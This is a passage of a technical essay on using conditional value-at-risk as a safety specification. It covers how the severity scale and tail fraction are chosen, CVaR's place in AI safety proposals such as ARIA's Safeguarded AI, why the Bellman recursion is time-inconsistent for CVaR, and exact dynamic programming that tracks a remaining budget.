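The choice of α can reverse the ranking. B is much worse than the modified version of A at α = 0.001, but much better at α = 10⁻⁶. A smaller α gives more weight to the rarest disasters, but makes the tail harder to estimate from data and ignores more of the ordinary failures. At α = 10⁻⁶, for example, A would have the same CVaR even if it failed in half of its runs.

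A specification can limit CVaR at several tail fractions, for example to 20 at α = 0.01 and to 1,000 at α = 10⁻⁶. The modified A would pass the first limit and fail the second. Using several limits comes closer to a societal risk curve, but there are more limits to choose and verify.

### The severity scale

The argument also depends on the numbers that people assign to different harms. If a committee scored B's severe failure as 100 instead of 1,000, B's CVaR at α = 0.01 would fall from 109 to 19, and B would meet the limit of 20 without any change to the controller.

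A probability limit also requires a judgement, but only about which outcomes count as failures. CVaR requires a judgement about how bad outcomes are relative to each other, such as how many minor injuries are as bad as one death, or how many short power cuts are as bad as a long one. Changing the unit of cost makes no difference if the limit changes with it, but changing these ratios can change which systems pass.

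Physical measurements can sometimes provide a scale for the cost. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems* defines the cost as the distance between the system's state and a set of safe states. This is precise and easy to compute, but it assumes that harm grows in proportion to distance. That assumption is wrong for a vehicle at the edge of a cliff, where going one metre too far causes nearly all the damage.

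The argument holds despite these objections, because a specification that avoids severity numbers and limits only the probability of failure still gives every failure the same weight, which is clearly wrong for controllers A and B. But the objections do show that a CVaR limit is only as credible as its severity scale, so a specification should state how both the scale and α were chosen.

### The outcomes outside the tail

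A CVaR limit at α = 0.01 restricts the worst 1% of outcomes. For the other 99%, it ensures only that none costs more than the limit. A controller that costs 10 in every run has the same CVaR as A, although its expected cost is about nine times as high. The natural remedy is to limit expected cost as well. Křetínský and Meggendorfer study requirements that combine limits on CVaR, expectation and VaR.

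*On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) describes a related trade-off in machine learning. To make a predictor more reliable in its worst cases, some developers train it by minimising the CVaR of its errors instead of the average error. The paper examines how this affects calibration and refinement. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, the events to which it gives a probability of 20% happen 20% of the time. Refinement is how well the predictions separate cases that turn out differently.

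Their analysis starts from an identity. With α as the tail fraction, and for continuous error distributions,

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \text{average error} + (1-\alpha)\big(\text{average error in the tail} - \text{average error outside it}\big).$$

Verma and colleagues then split each of the three averages into a calibration part and a refinement part. The errors outside the tail appear with a minus sign, and they conclude that minimising CVaR improves calibration and refinement in the tail but worsens both outside it. They suggest that CVaR may be a poor choice for training general-purpose language models, though it could be useful for fine-tuning them for particular safety-critical tasks.

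Errors outside the tail do not affect CVaR until they become large enough to enter it. Despite the minus sign, minimising CVaR does not reward a predictor for making these errors larger, because the overall average already includes them with weight $1-\alpha$, and this contribution exactly cancels the negative term. Accuracy outside the tail suffers only if the model has to give it up to do better in the worst cases.

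In their own simulation, they generated 5,000 artificial patients, 20% of whom had a disease, and trained one model on average error and another on CVaR. The CVaR model used a level of 0.30, which in their notation means averaging the worst 70% of errors. Its calibration error on patients with the disease was 7.53%, compared with 21.08% for the model trained on average error. But its calibration error on the whole population was also lower, at 3.67% compared with 6.44%. They do not report a separate figure for cases outside the tail, so the simulation does not show the predicted decline in performance there.

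Calibration inside the tail is also hard to measure, because the outcome of each case helps determine whether it belongs there. If a predictor correctly gives every patient in a group a 20% risk, its largest errors will be for the patients who turn out to be ill, and among them the forecast will look far too low. The result of Verma and colleagues is best read as a warning about what the training objective leaves out. Similarly, optimising CVaR alone does not reward a controller for keeping routine costs down.

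### Requirements in proposals for AI safety

The main proposals for specifying the safety of advanced AI express their requirements mostly as probabilities, though CVaR seems well suited to the task because failures could range from trivial mistakes to catastrophes.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee in "guaranteed safe" AI can be a proof that the system always meets its specification or a reliable upper bound on the probability that it does not. A weaker option is an estimate of a bound on the probability of harm that becomes more accurate with more computation. They also ask that the specification encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation. They do not mention CVaR, but they do mention the societal risk curve, which takes severity into account.

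Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a specification as a function that gives each combination of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the system passes if this value lies in a permitted set. This definition could accommodate a CVaR bound if costs have a maximum, because CVaR divided by that maximum is such a function. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly rule out specifications that evaluate the state of the world on an unbounded scale, because they want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, which would relieve the pressure to optimise further.

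If the cost scale has a maximum, CVaR counts any worse outcome as if it cost only that maximum. With a maximum of 1,000, the one-in-a-million disaster that costs 100,000 would count as 1,000, and the modified controller A would have a CVaR of about 10.1 instead of 19.999. The maximum therefore needs to be high enough to cover the disasters the specification is meant to prevent.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that grew out of similar ideas. Dalrymple (2024) set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI*. An AI "gatekeeper" would have to prove that another AI system met its specification before that system could operate. His example of a specification is a "quantitative upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences". The word "significantly" excludes minor harm, but the bound does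 not distinguish between degrees of serious harm. The plan does not mention CVaR either.

Dalrymple's specifications also involve counterfactuals. One of his examples limits the probability that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if the system had done nothing. CVaR cannot express this by itself, because it depends only on the distribution of costs, not on what caused them. A designer could build the comparison into the cost, for example by counting only harm that inaction would have avoided, and then limit the CVaR of that cost.

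Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, revised the plan in May 2026. The example specification in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. The revised plan treats the choice of acceptable risk levels as an open problem and calls for ways to let the people affected deliberate about them. Any CVaR requirement would need the same process to choose α and the severity scale.

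ARIA has cancelled the part of the programme that was to spend £18 million on developing machine-learning capabilities. Ammann writes that the money will instead go towards tools for mathematical modelling and verification. She explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million and now focuses its applications on cybersecurity, where it is spending £22 million on eight projects. It is due to end in late 2027.

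This change of focus makes CVaR less relevant to the programme's immediate work. A proof that software lacks a certain vulnerability is a pass/fail result, so CVaR adds nothing to a probability bound. It would be more useful in other applications that ARIA still names as possible, such as balancing an electricity grid, where failures range from a brief local power cut to a national blackout.

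## Why the Bellman recursion fails for CVaR

A CVaR limit is useful only if a planner can find a policy that meets it. The Bellman recursion finds the best policy for expected cost, but it can return the wrong policy for static CVaR, which is CVaR applied once to the total cost of the whole run. Explanations of this failure often run together three separate facts:

- The CVaR of a total cost does not follow from the CVaRs of its later stages. This is true even in a system where the controller has nothing to decide.
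- A controller that recalculates CVaR partway through a run may abandon a plan that was optimal at the start.
- The best action may depend on the costs that the run has already incurred, as well as on the current state.

### Conditional CVaRs do not determine the total

The tower property lets a planner replace everything that can happen after a state with one number. The two-step system shows what goes wrong when that number is a CVaR. As before, half of its runs cost 100 in Bad, and the rest reach Choice, where Gamble costs 80 with probability 0.4 and Safe always costs 60. Let α be 0.6, and suppose for now that the controller always gambles. The worst 60% of outcomes are then all of the 100s and half of the 80s, so

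$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.6}(C) = \frac{0.5\times100 + 0.1\times80}{0.6} = 96.67.$$

At the same α, the conditional CVaR is 100 in Bad and $(0.4\times80 + 0.2\times0)/0.6 = 53.33$ in Choice. The overall CVaR equals neither the average of these values, 76.67, nor their CVaR, $(0.5\times100 + 0.1\times53.33)/0.6 = 92.22$.

No formula can recover the CVaR of the total cost from the conditional CVaRs alone, because two continuations with the same conditional CVaR can lead to different CVaRs for the total. Suppose Choice also offered an action that always costs 53.33. Its conditional CVaR would be the same as Gamble's, but the CVaR of the total would be 92.22 instead of 96.67.

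Other risk measures have the same problem. In *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012), Shapiro studied coherent measures that are law-invariant, meaning that they depend only on the probability distribution of the cost. He proved that, on finite scenario trees, applying such measures one step at a time gives a law-invariant result only for the expectation and the worst case. Shapiro and Li conclude in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) that no sequence of law-invariant coherent measures, applied step by step, reproduces CVaR. Entropic risk can keep a simple recursion because it is not coherent, so Shapiro's result does not apply to it.

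### The plan reverses

Now let the controller choose between the two actions in Choice, still with α = 0.6.

| | CVaR of the total, from the start | Fresh CVaR on arrival in Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 93.33 | 60 |
| Gamble | 96.67 | 53.33 |

From the start, Safe is better, so the controller plans to take it. But if the run reaches Choice and the controller calculates the CVaR of the remaining cost from there, Gamble is better. The controller switches to Gamble even though the plan already accounted for everything it has observed. This violates time consistency, which requires a plan that is best at the start to remain best at later stages.

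The two calculations use the same α but average different shares of the outcomes in Choice. When calculated from the start, the tail contains the worst 60% of all outcomes. Bad accounts for 50 percentage points, which leaves 10 for Choice. Those 10 points are the worst fifth of the outcomes in Choice, where Gamble always costs 80 and Safe costs 60. The calculation made on arrival at Choice averages the worst three fifths instead. For Gamble, a third of those outcomes cost nothing, so its score falls below Safe's 60.

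A controller that evaluated Choice at a tail fraction of one fifth would keep to its plan, but that fraction depends on the rest of the system. If Bad cost nothing, every outcome in Choice would belong to the tail, and Gamble would have the lower CVaR when evaluated from the start, at 26.67 against 50. If Bad still cost 100 but had a probability of 0.1, Gamble would again have the lower CVaR, at 64.67 against 66.67.

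The recursion cannot take this into account because it works backwards, ranking the actions in a state before the planner has settled how likely the run is to reach that state. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, state this as a condition on objectives: the ranking of actions in a state must not depend on the probability of reaching it. The last example breaks this condition, since lowering the probability of Bad from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the probability of reaching Choice and reverses the ranking there. They conclude that a planner that optimises strictly backwards cannot handle typical requirements on the tail, even if it stores the whole distribution of future costs for each state. The objectives it can handle mostly amount to the expected value of some fixed increasing function of the total cost.

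The recursion also relies on monotonicity, and the reversal shows that CVaR's monotonicity is too weak. CVaR satisfies the monotonicity axiom, but the recursion requires that a better score in one state never worsen the score of the whole plan. Expected cost meets this requirement because it has both monotonicity and the tower property. CVaR does not meet it. Switching from Safe to Gamble improves the score of Choice from 60 to 53.33 and leaves Bad unchanged, but worsens the score of the plan from 93.33 to 96.67.

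### The best action depends on past costs

The best policy in the two-step system is still Markov, because there is only one way to reach Choice. A small change makes the best action depend on the earlier cost. Suppose every run goes to Choice, but the first move has a cost of 60 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The controller can then base its action on the cost incurred so far, which gives four deterministic policies.

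| Action after paying 0 | Action after paying 60 | CVaR of the total at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Gamble | 86.67 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 93.33 |
| Safe | Safe | 110 |
| Gamble | Safe | 113.33 |

The best policy takes Safe after a zero-cost first move and Gamble after a high-cost one. A Markov policy cannot do this, because the state and the step are the same in both cases. Randomising doesn't help either. As Shapiro and Li note, CVaR is concave in the probability distribution, so the CVaR of a random mixture of two policies is never lower than the weighted average of their CVaRs. No Markov policy can therefore achieve a CVaR below 93.33.

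The threshold formula explains the pattern. For the best policy, the minimising threshold $z$ is 60, and only the cost above it incurs the penalty. After a free first move, the controller has 60 left before it reaches the threshold. Safe uses exactly 60, while Gamble overruns by 20 with probability 0.4, or 8 on average, so Safe is better. After a first move that costs 60, the controller has nothing left. Safe then overruns by 60 and Gamble by 32 on average, so Gamble is better. The two actions are equally good when the controller has 46.67 left.

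The controller takes more risk after an expensive start. Once a run has reached the threshold, every further unit of cost counts equally, so the controller minimises only expected cost. When some allowance remains, the objective favours avoiding outcomes that exceed it.

This follows from the failure of the tower property. A single number is no longer enough for Choice, and we need a different one for each remaining budget, the amount left before the threshold. Adding the remaining budget to the state restores an exact recursion. Without it, a learning algorithm may be unable to represent the best policy. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* reports that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR, which improve a policy by small adjustments to its parameters, search only among Markov policies. In the modified system, such a method would do no better than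 93.33 however long it trained.

Dependence on the past does not by itself make an objective time-inconsistent. Suppose the controller in the modified system minimises the probability that the total cost exceeds 60. It should take Safe after a free first move, because the total then never exceeds 60, and Gamble after an expensive one, because Safe would then certainly take the total above 60. This is the same history-dependent policy as before. But a controller that recalculates the probability in Choice, including the cost already incurred, still chooses the action it had planned.

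### The case for requiring consistency

*On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (Shapiro, 2008) argues from the principle that an optimal decision should not depend on scenarios the decision maker already knows cannot happen. Static CVaR violates this principle because the planner chooses the threshold at the start using every scenario, including those the run later rules out. A controller in Choice can no longer reach Bad, yet whether it should take Safe still depends on the cost it would have incurred in Bad.

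Shapiro derives dynamic programming equations for CVaR by adding the threshold as a variable chosen at the first stage, but he still classifies the problem as time-inconsistent. A planner can therefore solve a problem whose solution is not time-consistent. He also grants that a controller can carry out a time-inconsistent policy, and he presents time consistency as one more consideration in choosing an objective.

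Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014) give a more practical argument in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*. They call a policy time-consistent only if the decision maker will actually carry out its later decisions. Otherwise, the first decision is based on a wrong prediction of what the decision maker will do later.

They illustrate this with an investor who starts with a wealth of 1 and can buy a risky asset in each of two periods. The asset gains 100% or loses 50%, with equal probability. The investor gives equal weight to expected final wealth and to average wealth in the worst 5% of outcomes. The best initial plan is to put half of the money into the risky asset in the first period, then everything if the asset rises and nothing if it falls. But an investor who solves the problem again after a rise puts nothing into it.

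The original plan is bold after a rise because the four outcomes are equally likely, so the worst 5% falls entirely within the worst outcome, which is in the other branch. Risk therefore has no effect on the plan after a rise. In the two-step system, the plan was cautious and the recalculation was bold, so the reversal can go in either direction.

The decisions the investor actually takes are worth 9.09% less, by the original criterion, than the planned ones. With ten periods and a weight of 0.8 on the tail, the loss reaches 67.58%. It is zero in this example when the investor considers only the expectation or only the tail. The loss arises because the investor plans one course of action and follows another, so the investor could avoid it by sticking to the original plan or by adopting a consistent objective. Rudloff and colleagues recommend the consistent objective. They accept that following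 the original equations to the end would also restore consistency, but report the objection that the criterion would then make no economic sense at the later stages.

Replanning can even make every outcome worse. Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, describe a traveller who can drive from A to C through B or through B′. Traffic is busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller finds out only on reaching B or B′. The road through B takes 60 minutes in normal traffic and 120 in busy traffic. The road through B′ takes 70 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic it takes 80 minutes with probability 0.8 and 160 with probability 0.2. At α = 0.2, the tail consists of the busy days, so the CVaR is 120 minutes through B and 96 through B′, and the traveller sets off for B′.

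A traveller who recomputes CVaR at α = 0.2 on reaching B′ crosses over to B, whatever the traffic. In busy traffic, for example, the rest of the trip takes 115 minutes via B, while the worst fifth of trips straight on from B′ take 150. The traveller therefore drives from A to B′ to B to C, which always takes five minutes longer than going directly through B.

### Consistency and ties

Objectives with a valid recursion do not fully guarantee that plans remain optimal either. Osogami and Morimura distinguish two properties, which are easiest to explain for two plans $Y$ and $Z$, where a lower score is better:

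- An objective is time-consistent if $Y$ scores no worse than $Z$ now whenever it is certain to score no worse at the next stage. This makes the Bellman equation valid.
- An objective is optimality-consistent if $Y$ scores strictly better than $Z$ now whenever it is certain to score no worse at the next stage and has some chance of scoring better. This ensures that every plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal.

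Static CVaR, recalculated at the same α, has neither property. In the two-step system, Gamble has the same CVaR as Safe if the run enters Bad and a lower one if it enters Choice, but a higher one from the start. The worst-case cost is time-consistent but not optimality-consistent. From the start, the worst-case cost is 100 with either action, so both plans are optimal. In Choice, it is 60 for Safe and 80 for Gamble, so only Safe is optimal. The recursion finds Safe because it takes the best action in every state, but another algorithm could return Gamble.

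Nested CVaR, which applies CVaR at every step to the risk value of the next step, can produce similar ties. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018), in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs*, attribute these ties to a lack of strict monotonicity. A strictly monotone measure rises whenever the cost rises in some outcomes and falls in none. CVaR is not strictly monotone unless α is 1, because a small cost increase outside the tail leaves it unchanged. Osogami and Morimura show that mixing some expected cost into the measure at each step ensures both properties.

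Static CVaR leaves similar ties. At α = 0.5, Bad accounts for the whole tail of the two-step system's cost distribution, so the CVaR is 100 with either action in Choice. A designer can break such ties by picking the tied policy with the lowest expected cost.

### The case for commitment

The arguments for consistency are strongest for someone who can reconsider at every step, such as an investor. By contrast, a designer fixes a safety requirement before the system runs, the requirement covers the whole run, and a verifier checks a policy against it. If the limit on CVaR is 95 at α = 0.6, the plan to take Safe meets it, with a CVaR of 93.33. A controller that recalculates in Choice takes Gamble and exceeds the limit, with a CVaR of 96.67, so the designer would see the recalculation as the fault.

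The principle about impossible scenarios is also much less persuasive when many copies of a system are in use. Suppose a manufacturer operates 1,000 copies of the two-step system. About 500 enter Bad and 500 enter Choice. The 600 most expensive runs are the 500 in Bad and 100 of those in Choice. With Safe, those 100 runs cost 60 each. With Gamble, about 200 of the runs in Choice lose, so the worst 100 cost 80 each. Bad can no longer happen to a controller in Choice, but it does happen to half of the fleet, and the requirement covers the whole fleet.

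An ordinary limit on the probability of failure can also hold at the start of a run and be violated later. With Safe, the two-step system fails with probability 0.5, which meets a limit of 0.6, but once a run enters Bad, its probability of failure is 1. Few people would call the original limit incoherent for that reason. Osogami and Morimura make the same observation about constraints, including those written in a logic popular in model checking.

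They suggest strengthening such a constraint so that it must hold from every state the run can reach. In the two-step system this is impossible for a CVaR limit of 95, since Bad costs 100 whatever the controller does. Where it is possible, it can considerably worsen the average result. Defourny and colleagues give an example in which the aim is to maximise average profit while making a profit at least half of the time. Requiring the constraint to hold from each intermediate state as well lowers the best average profit from 1.12 to 0.92 for deterministic policies, but only from 1.32 to 1.29 for randomised ones.

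Defourny and colleagues nevertheless find it paradoxical that a controller that knows its current state should have to consider states it did not reach. They would use such local requirements as a heuristic for planning backwards, then check whether the resulting policy meets the original requirement. This is compatible with verification because the final check decides whether the policy is acceptable, but the heuristic may miss policies that would have passed. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (2016) concludes that requiring consistency in the objective itself conflicts with several desirable classical properties of risk measures.

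A charge of inconsistency also assumes a particular way of judging the later stages. Pichler and colleagues define time consistency relative to the preferences assumed at each stage, which may depend on what has happened so far but not on the controller's decisions. Applying CVaR afresh at the same α is only one possible preference. Evaluating Choice at a tail fraction of one fifth would make Safe consistent. In larger problems, however, the right fraction depends on what the controller would do in other branches, and their definition doesn't allow preferences to depend on that.

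Shapiro and Li drop that restriction and choose the later risk measures to fit the policy. They can then make any policy time-consistent, as long as no alternative action is certain to cost less at the next move. Because this works for good and bad policies alike, time-consistency of this kind is not evidence that a policy is good. The result does show, however, that inconsistency with one set of later preferences is not enough reason to reject a policy.

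For a safety specification, the case for commitment is the stronger one if two conditions hold. First, the system must run the policy that the verifier checked, or carry the original threshold forward when it replans. Defourny and colleagues note that planners commonly optimise tail criteria in rolling-horizon setups, which solve the problem again as the run proceeds. Optimising a fresh CVaR at each step would bring back the reversal. Second, the model must remain credible. If the controller learns before choosing that Gamble loses with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4, Gamble's CVaR from the start becomes 90, which is better than Safe's 93.33, so keeping to Safe would mean following a plan that was optimal only for the wrong model.

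## Exact dynamic programming with a remaining budget

A controller that commits to a plan must track how much of its original threshold is left. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) proved in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* that it needs no other information about the past. Once the state includes the remaining threshold, the ordinary Bellman recursion minimises static CVaR exactly.

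### The method

By the threshold formula, CVaR is the minimum over $z$ of $z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[(C-z)_+]$. The method minimises over policies first and over $z$ last:

1. Fix a threshold $z$.
2. Add the remaining budget $b$ to the state. It starts at $z$, and every move lowers it by the cost of that move. It may fall below zero.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the lowest expected excess over the budget.
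4. Compare the results for different thresholds and keep the best.

Let $U_t(s,b)$ be the lowest expected amount by which the cost still to come exceeds $b$, when the system is in state $s$ after $t$ steps. At the end there is nothing left to pay, so the excess is zero unless the budget is already negative:

$$U_T(s,b) = (-b)_+, \qquad U_t(s,b) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; U_{t+1}\big(s',\, b - c(s,a,s')\big).$$

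The lowest achievable CVaR from the initial state $s_0$ is then

$$\min_z h(z), \qquad h(z) = z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,U_0(s_0, z).$$

One backward pass fills in $U$ for every budget, and therefore for every threshold. The tail fraction α appears only in $h$, so the same table can be used for every α. When the system runs, the controller starts with the best $z$ as its budget, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and looks up the action for its current state, budget and step.

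Many models also discount costs, multiplying a cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The new budget is then $(b-c)/\gamma$, because the same budget covers more of the later, discounted costs. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out that one extra number is still enough for CVaR, since scaling the cost and the threshold together scales the excess by the same factor. For the wider family of risk measures it studies, the value functions need two.

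### Why it is exact

The two minimisations can be done in either order, because both orders find the smallest value over all pairs of a policy and a threshold. We still need to show that, for a fixed $z$, the recursion finds the lowest expected excess that any policy can achieve, including policies that use the full history.

The pair $(s,b)$ can be treated as the state of a new MDP whose transitions have zero cost and whose terminal cost is $(-b)_+$. The final budget is $z - C$, so the terminal cost equals the excess, $(C-z)_+$. The distribution of the next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the new system is Markov, and the objective is an ordinary expectation. The proof that Markov policies are enough for expected cost therefore applies, so no policy, randomised or not, beats the one that takes the minimising action for each state, budget and step. The controller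 can follow that policy in the original system because it can compute $b$ from $z$ and the costs incurred so far.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) uses the method as the planning step of an algorithm that learns costs from human comparisons, some of which an adversary has falsified.

Bäuerle and Ott also use the method to respond to the objection of time inconsistency. If a decision maker fixes $z$ at the start instead of α, the objective is an expected overrun, and the plan remains optimal at every later stage as long as the controller keeps track of the remaining budget. Scenarios that can no longer happen then have no influence on later decisions. In the two-step system, a threshold of $z = 60$ corresponds to any α between 0.5 and about 0.77. A designer whose specification states α still has to search for $z$, and the other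 branches affect that search.

### Solving the two-step system

In the two-step system, half of the runs cost 100 in Bad. The others reach Choice, where Gamble costs 80 with probability 0.4 and Safe always costs 60. Reaching Choice costs nothing, so the remaining budget there is still $z$. For $z$ between 0 and 60, the expected excess is $60 - z$ with Safe and $0.4\,(80 - z) = 32 - 0.4z$ with Gamble. The two are equal at $z = 46.67$. Gamble is better below that point, and Safe is better from there until the budget reaches 80, when the expected excess is zero for both.

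The start state averages the excess in Choice with the excess in Bad, which is $100 - z$ up to $z = 100$. With α = 0.6, this gives:

| Threshold $z$ | Best action in Choice | Expected excess from the start | $h(z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | 66 | 110 |
| 46.67 | either | 33.33 | 102.22 |
| 60 | Safe | 20 | 93.33 |
| 80 | either | 10 | 96.67 |
| 100 | either | 0 | 100 |

The minimum is 93.33 at $z = 60$, which matches the CVaR found by comparing the two plans directly. A controller that arrives in Choice with this budget chooses Safe.

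In a finite system, the search over $z$ can also be exact. For each policy, its VaR is an optimal threshold and is always one of the possible total costs, so checking 0, 60, 80 and 100 is enough here.

### The search over thresholds is not convex

For a fixed policy, $h$ is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as $z$ grows, so a search can go downhill until it stops improving. But the best policy changes with $z$, and the lower of two convex curves need not be convex. In the example, the best action changes at $z = 46.67$, and the slope of $h$ drops from $-1/6$ just below that point to $-2/3$ just above it, so $h$ is not convex.

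At α = 0.6 this causes no problem, because $h$ still has only one local minimum. At α = 0.8 it has two. The lower is 82.5 at $z = 0$, where the controller chooses Gamble, and the other is 85 at $z = 60$, where it chooses Safe. A peak of 88.33 at $z = 46.67$ separates them. A descent search that starts at $z = 70$ therefore stops at $z = 60$ and returns Safe, although Gamble has the lower CVaR.

Checking a grid of thresholds avoids the problem. A larger threshold never increases the expected excess, so rounding the best $z$ up by some amount raises $h$ by at most that amount. A grid with spacing 0.1 therefore contains a threshold whose $h$ is within 0.1 of the minimum for any α, if the table is exact.

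Bäuerle and Ott found the same lack of convexity in a casino game. A gambler starts with a capital of 5 and plays five rounds, staking any whole number up to her current capital and winning each round with probability 0.8. Betting everything each time maximises her expected final capital, but leaves her with 160 about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. This policy is still optimal at α = 0.877, but at α = 0.025 she should never bet. The policy for α = 0.508 had an average final capital of 12.31 in the worst 50.8% of its 100,000 simulated runs, compared with 0 for betting everything and 5 for never betting.

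### The size of the table

The budget can be any real number, even if the original system has only a few states. If all costs are whole numbers, the table is finite but may be large. Suppose a system has 1,000 states, 100 steps and whole-number costs from 0 to 100 at each step. The expected-cost recursion stores 1,000 values per step. The total cost can be anything from 0 to 10,000, so the remaining-budget recursion stores up to about 10 million values per step. With costs to two decimal places, that rises to about a billion.

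Budgets outside this range need no separate entries. If costs are never negative, a controller whose budget has run out minimises expected cost, whatever the size of the deficit. If the budget is at least the maximum remaining cost, the excess is zero.

When costs have no convenient common unit, there can be far more possible totals. Suppose a run has 30 steps, and each step costs either nothing or a fixed amount that doubles from one step to the next. Every combination of costs then has a different total, so there are more than a billion possible totals.

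Hau and colleagues report that researchers have considered the method inefficient in practice because this variable is continuous. Many instead used a decomposition that tracks a tail fraction between 0 and 1. Hau and colleagues show that this decomposition can return the wrong policy, but their objection does not apply to the remaining-budget method.

Another disadvantage affects learning more than planning. The augmented system assigns no cost until the end of the run, when it assigns the whole excess at once. A planner with a model can work backwards from the end, but a trial-and-error learning algorithm has to determine which of perhaps a hundred earlier actions caused the final cost.

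### Charging for the overrun as it happens

Muni and colleagues (2026) remove this delay in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*. They also identify a more serious problem with discounted systems that run forever. Such systems have no last step, so a planner starts with a guess for $U$ and applies the update

$$U(s,b) \;\leftarrow\; \min_a\, \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; U\!\left(s',\, \frac{b - c(s,a,s')}{\gamma}\right)$$

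until the values settle. No cost appears in this update except inside the budget. If the initial guess is zero everywhere, it stays zero everywhere, and every action looks equally good. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only bounded function that the update leaves unchanged, and that the update brings any two bounded functions closer together by a factor of γ. Every bounded guess therefore converges to the useless answer.

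This does not contradict Bäuerle and Ott. The true $U$ is unbounded, because a budget of minus one million implies an excess of at least one million. They start from $(-b)_+$ and prove that the update converges to $U$ within a restricted class of functions with this shape. Problems arise when a designer replaces the exact function with a table or a neural network, which may not stay in that class.

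The remedy is to subtract the unbounded part. Converted to costs, Muni and colleagues work with $\bar U(s,b) = U(s,b) - (-b)_+$, which leaves out any deficit that the run already has. The update for $\bar U$ contains a cost for each move:

$$\tilde c = (c - b)_+ - (-b)_+ .$$

If costs are never negative, $\tilde c$ is the part of the current cost that the remaining budget does not cover. Suppose a run starts with a budget of 60 and has undiscounted costs of 50, 30 and 20, so the total exceeds the budget by 40. The older formulation assigns no cost to the three moves and a cost of 40 at the end, while the new one assigns costs of 0, 20 and 20 to the moves. In general, the new costs add up to the final excess because each one is the amount by which the deficit grows during that move.

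With this change, the update still brings any two bounded functions closer by a factor of γ, but its only fixed point is now the correct $\bar U$, so the starting guess no longer matters. For example, a system with one state, a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9 has a discounted total of 10. Starting from zero with no budget, the old update stays at zero, while the new one gives 1, 1.9 and 2.71 in the first three rounds and reaches 9.95 after 50.

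### Bounds from a rounded budget

A computer still cannot store a value for every real budget. Muni and colleagues use a grid with spacing Δ and round the budget to a grid point after every move. For non-negative costs, the direction of rounding determines which kind of bound results. Rounding down takes budget away, so the computed CVaR is never below the true minimum. Rounding up gives budget away, so the result is never above it. In both cases the error is at most

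$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}.$$

Muni and colleagues also prove that the policy obtained by rounding down has a true CVaR no higher than the computed value, which is the guarantee a safety specification needs. Suppose the limit on CVaR is 20. If rounding down gives 19, the policy provably meets the limit in the model. If rounding up gives 21, no policy can meet it. If the limit lies between the two results, the designer needs a finer grid. A strict proof must also account for the error from stopping the computation before the values fully converge, which they also bound.

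The guarantee is weak for rare tails because α is in the denominator of the error bound. The paper's main experiment uses γ = 0.9 and 5,000 budget levels between −110 and 110, so Δ is 0.044. The guaranteed error is then about 0.8 at α = 0.5 but about 40 at α = 0.01, in a system whose discounted total cost cannot exceed 100. Guaranteeing an error below 1 at α = 0.01 would take about 90,000 levels between 0 and 100. The actual error may be much smaller than the guarantee, and in the experiment the two bounds moved closer to the optimal value as the grid became finer.

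The experiment places a robot on a four-by-five grid. Each move costs 1, or 10 in a crater, and the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75. It can reach its goal through a short corridor near the crater or by a longer, safer route. One algorithm plans with the known probabilities, while the other, a form of Q-learning, learns from 75,000 simulated trips. Because the change in budget depends only on the observed cost, the learner can use each move to update its estimates for all 5,000 budget levels. For the estimates to converge, the robot must therefore keep trying every action in every square, but not with every budget.

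Each algorithm ran once with each of ten random seeds, and every run produced policies for all tail fractions. Muni and colleagues simulated 10,000 trips for each policy. For small α, both algorithms achieved a better CVaR than a policy that minimises expected cost, and the robot entered the crater less often as α fell. The two algorithms gave very similar results except at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot starts to take the longer route and the learned results varied more.

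These results support the theory on a map of 20 squares. Muni and colleagues compare the new algorithms with each other and with the expected-cost policy, but not with the older formulation, so the experiment does not show how much the earlier signal speeds up learning. They name the restriction to small tables as a limitation and suggest neural networks as the next step. The convergence proof for their learning algorithm covers only the table version.

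### Storing distributions or two functions

A planner can also store the whole probability distribution of the remaining cost for each state and budget, instead of one expected excess. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) develops this approach for a broad class of objectives. Its version of the budget, called "stock", is a chosen starting value plus the past rewards. At each step, the planner picks the action whose resulting distribution scores best and stores that distribution rather than its score.

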